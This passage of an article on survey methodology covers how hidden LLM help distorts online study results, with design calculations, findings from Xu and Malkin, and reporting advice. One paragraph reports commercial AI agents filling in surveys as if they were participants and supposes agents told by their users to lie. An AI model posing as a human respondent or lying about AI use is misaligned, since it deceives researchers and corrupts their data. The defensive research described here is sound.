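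The unaided score is more certain than the everyday score. Suppose help never lowers anyone's score but may raise some people's scores more than others'. The unaided score must still be between 47 and 52, because only 5% of the second group had help. The everyday score could be anywhere from 54 to 74, even if the everyday users are that 5% plus some of the people who get help only when it is allowed, because those who would ask at home might gain much more or much less than the others. Researchers can narrow this range by asking everyone, before the quiz, how they would normally look up a health question, and then estimating the effect of help separately for people who would ask a chatbot.

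Hidden use causes the opposite pattern. If 15% of the second group really used AI, the effect per user is 22 / 0.45, or about 49 points. The estimated unaided score drops from 50 to about 45, while the estimated everyday score falls only from 66 to 64. The everyday rate of 40% is between the two groups' rates, so the data allow a fairly good estimate of the everyday score. No group had a rate of zero, so a supervised no-AI arm is most valuable for estimating the unaided score.

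Permission to use AI may also affect behaviour directly. People who have it could make less effort, and people who have just promised to work alone could try harder. If the promise alone raised the second group's average by 2 points, the true effect would be 24 / 0.55, or about 44 points instead of 40. Each point of direct effect shifts the estimate by 1.8 points. Researchers could check for this by adding a few tasks that a chatbot can't help with, such as counting moving shapes on the screen. If the groups differ on those tasks, permission has changed more than AI use.

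The design also needs many participants. If unaided scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 40 would be roughly 34 to 46 with 500 people in each group, and about 23 to 57 with 55 in each group. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

### Whether people respond to instructions

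If allowing or banning LLMs doesn't change whether people use them, the calculation divides by a number close to zero. Xu and Malkin tested how far instructions and survey design affect LLM use. In July and August 2025, they ran five versions of their drone survey with 250 people in total, about 50 per version.

| Platform | Version of the survey | Suspected LLM use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Basic, five minutes | 8% |
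| Prolific | Longer, ten minutes | 2% |
| Prolific | Basic, with a request not to use AI | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | Basic, five minutes | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | Basic, with copying and pasting disabled | At least 27.5% |

The request appeared on its own page, explained that the research needed "real opinions of real people", and asked participants either to agree to work without AI or to say that they couldn't guarantee it. The fall from 8% to 0% represents only four people and was not statistically significant. A study would need about 550 people in each group to reliably detect a fall from 8% to 4%. Xu and Malkin had expected the longer survey to lead more people to use an LLM, but found no sign that it did.

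On Mechanical Turk, blocking pasting seems to have greatly reduced LLM use, although the rates with and without the block aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers' usual way of identifying LLM use relied on copying and pasting. The data did not improve, and 29.4% of participants in the blocked version gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* suggests designing tasks that make AI use difficult or unattractive. That is reasonable when the only aim is to keep AI out, but it works poorly for an encouragement design, because anything that makes pasting difficult can also change people's answers in other ways.

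Asking participants not to use AI may have had more effect on AI agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill in the survey. In 30 attempts each at the basic version, Claude's agent completed it 17 times and Perplexity's 21 times, while Gemini's always refused. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Claude's agent never completed it and Perplexity's completed it seven times, each time ticking the option that it couldn't guarantee to avoid AI. Newer agents, or agents whose users tell them to lie, may behave differently.

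Earlier research on people is more encouraging. Xu and Malkin note that such requests were effective in Veselovsky and colleagues' summarising experiments, although the measures tried did not stop LLM use entirely.

A researcher on Prolific still gains little by comparing an ordinary survey with one that asks people to avoid AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that assisted submissions there are rare and come mostly from a few heavy users, so there is little AI use to prevent. Even if the request reduced use by 8 percentage points, the study would need about 47 times as many participants, (0.55 / 0.08)², as one with a 55-point difference to estimate the effect of AI equally precisely. Nearly all the difference in use therefore has to come from the group that is not asked to avoid AI. That group's instructions must explicitly permit AI, and preferably invite people to use it, because the platform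 forbids it unless a researcher asks for it. None of Xu and Malkin's five versions did this, so their experiments do not show how many people would accept.

### When nobody knows who had help

Many studies have only one version and no record of AI use. Researchers can still ask how much hidden AI help would overturn their conclusion, which is the kind of sensitivity analysis Lin recommends in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*.

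Suppose the health service tests its leaflet online. The group with the leaflet averages 6.6 out of 10 and the group without it 6.0. If a share *s* of a group had help and scored 10, the average among everyone else in the group was:

(observed average − 10 × *s*) / (1 − *s*)

| Had help, without leaflet | Had help, with leaflet | Effect of leaflet among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.60 |
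| 5% | 5% | 0.63 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.46 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.26 |
| 1% | 16% | About 0 |

Help hardly matters if the groups had equal amounts of it. The effect disappears only if about 16% of the leaflet group had help and almost nobody else did, which might happen if the leaflet encouraged people to look things up. The health service has to judge whether 16% is plausible based on where it found its participants. The leaflet result would be fairly safe if 1% of the supplier's responses are suspect, but unreliable if 16% are, and Retraction Watch described suppliers of both kinds.

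The formula describes only the people who had no help. If those who sought help knew less than the others, the whole group's unaided average would be lower than the formula gives, so a careful analysis would also vary the assumed difference in knowledge between the two groups. It would vary the score of 10 as well, since chatbots make mistakes. Xu and Malkin's simpler advice to readers is to be more suspicious of small effects and marginal results in online surveys.

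### Choosing a sample to suit the claim

A supervised sample costs far more per person than an online panel, so few researchers can afford to use one for everything. Lin proposes sorting data collection by its evidential role, meaning what the data will be used to prove. The health service could test its questions on a panel, where a little undisclosed AI help would do no harm. It should pay for supervision when it produces the figure that ministers will quote as the nation's health knowledge.

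A study could also invite a random tenth of its panel to take a quiz under supervision while the rest take it unsupervised. If the invited people average 50 and the rest 53, the 3-point difference estimates the combined effect of hidden help and the different setting. This works only if most of those invited turn up, because people who choose to come may be unusually knowledgeable.

Address-based sampling protects a survey well against fraudulent participants and mass-produced AI responses. Researchers draw home addresses at random from a postal list and invite the residents by letter, so nobody can join by signing up on a website, whether with one account or dozens. This usually gives a more representative sample than a panel of volunteers, but it doesn't stop a genuine resident from asking ChatGPT for an answer. A survey of unaided knowledge would also need an interviewer in the home, though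 an interviewer might be a disadvantage when studying everyday behaviour.

Technical safeguards are a cheaper alternative to supervision. Xu and Malkin suggest that platforms could offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams, although participants could still use their phones. In *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need several safeguards at once because no single one is enough. But safeguards can invade people's privacy and make surveys harder to use for those who rely on assistive technology. If people drop out for these reasons, the sample may contain fewer AI-assisted answers but will also be less representative of the population. Anders and colleagues accept that laboratory studies will sometimes be the better choice.

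### What researchers should report

Readers can't judge a result unless they know what participants were allowed to use. Xu and Malkin found that survey-based papers mostly don't discuss how the researchers dealt with LLMs. Anders and colleagues want journals to require authors to state their safeguards and rules for excluding suspected bots. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* calls for a minimum reporting checklist for the online studies most at risk.

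For an experiment with AI, the records listed earlier supply most of what a report needs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that researchers should define compliance before they start, for example as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. Their main result should compare everyone according to the group they were assigned to, with the effect on actual users as a check. It also provides a model sentence for stating a conclusion. For the hypothetical quiz, it might read:

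> Allowing adults on a British online panel to use an LLM, rather than asking them not to, raised their scores on a ten-question health quiz by an estimated 22 points out of 100. This estimate comes from a single session in December 2026, and claims about other models, tasks or populations need further evidence.

A real report would add the confidence interval and the names of the models that people used. Even without these details, the sentence is hard to mistake for a claim about what the public knows or about AI in general. Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines leads to better studies.

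If researchers publish exactly how they identify AI use, future participants can learn to avoid detection. Lin therefore wants rules that balance open science against the need to keep safeguards effective. Researchers could report how many responses they excluded and how including them would change the results, but share the precise tests only with reviewers and other researchers who ask. They can publish the model version, the system prompt and the wording of the permission in full, because these details don't carry the same risk.
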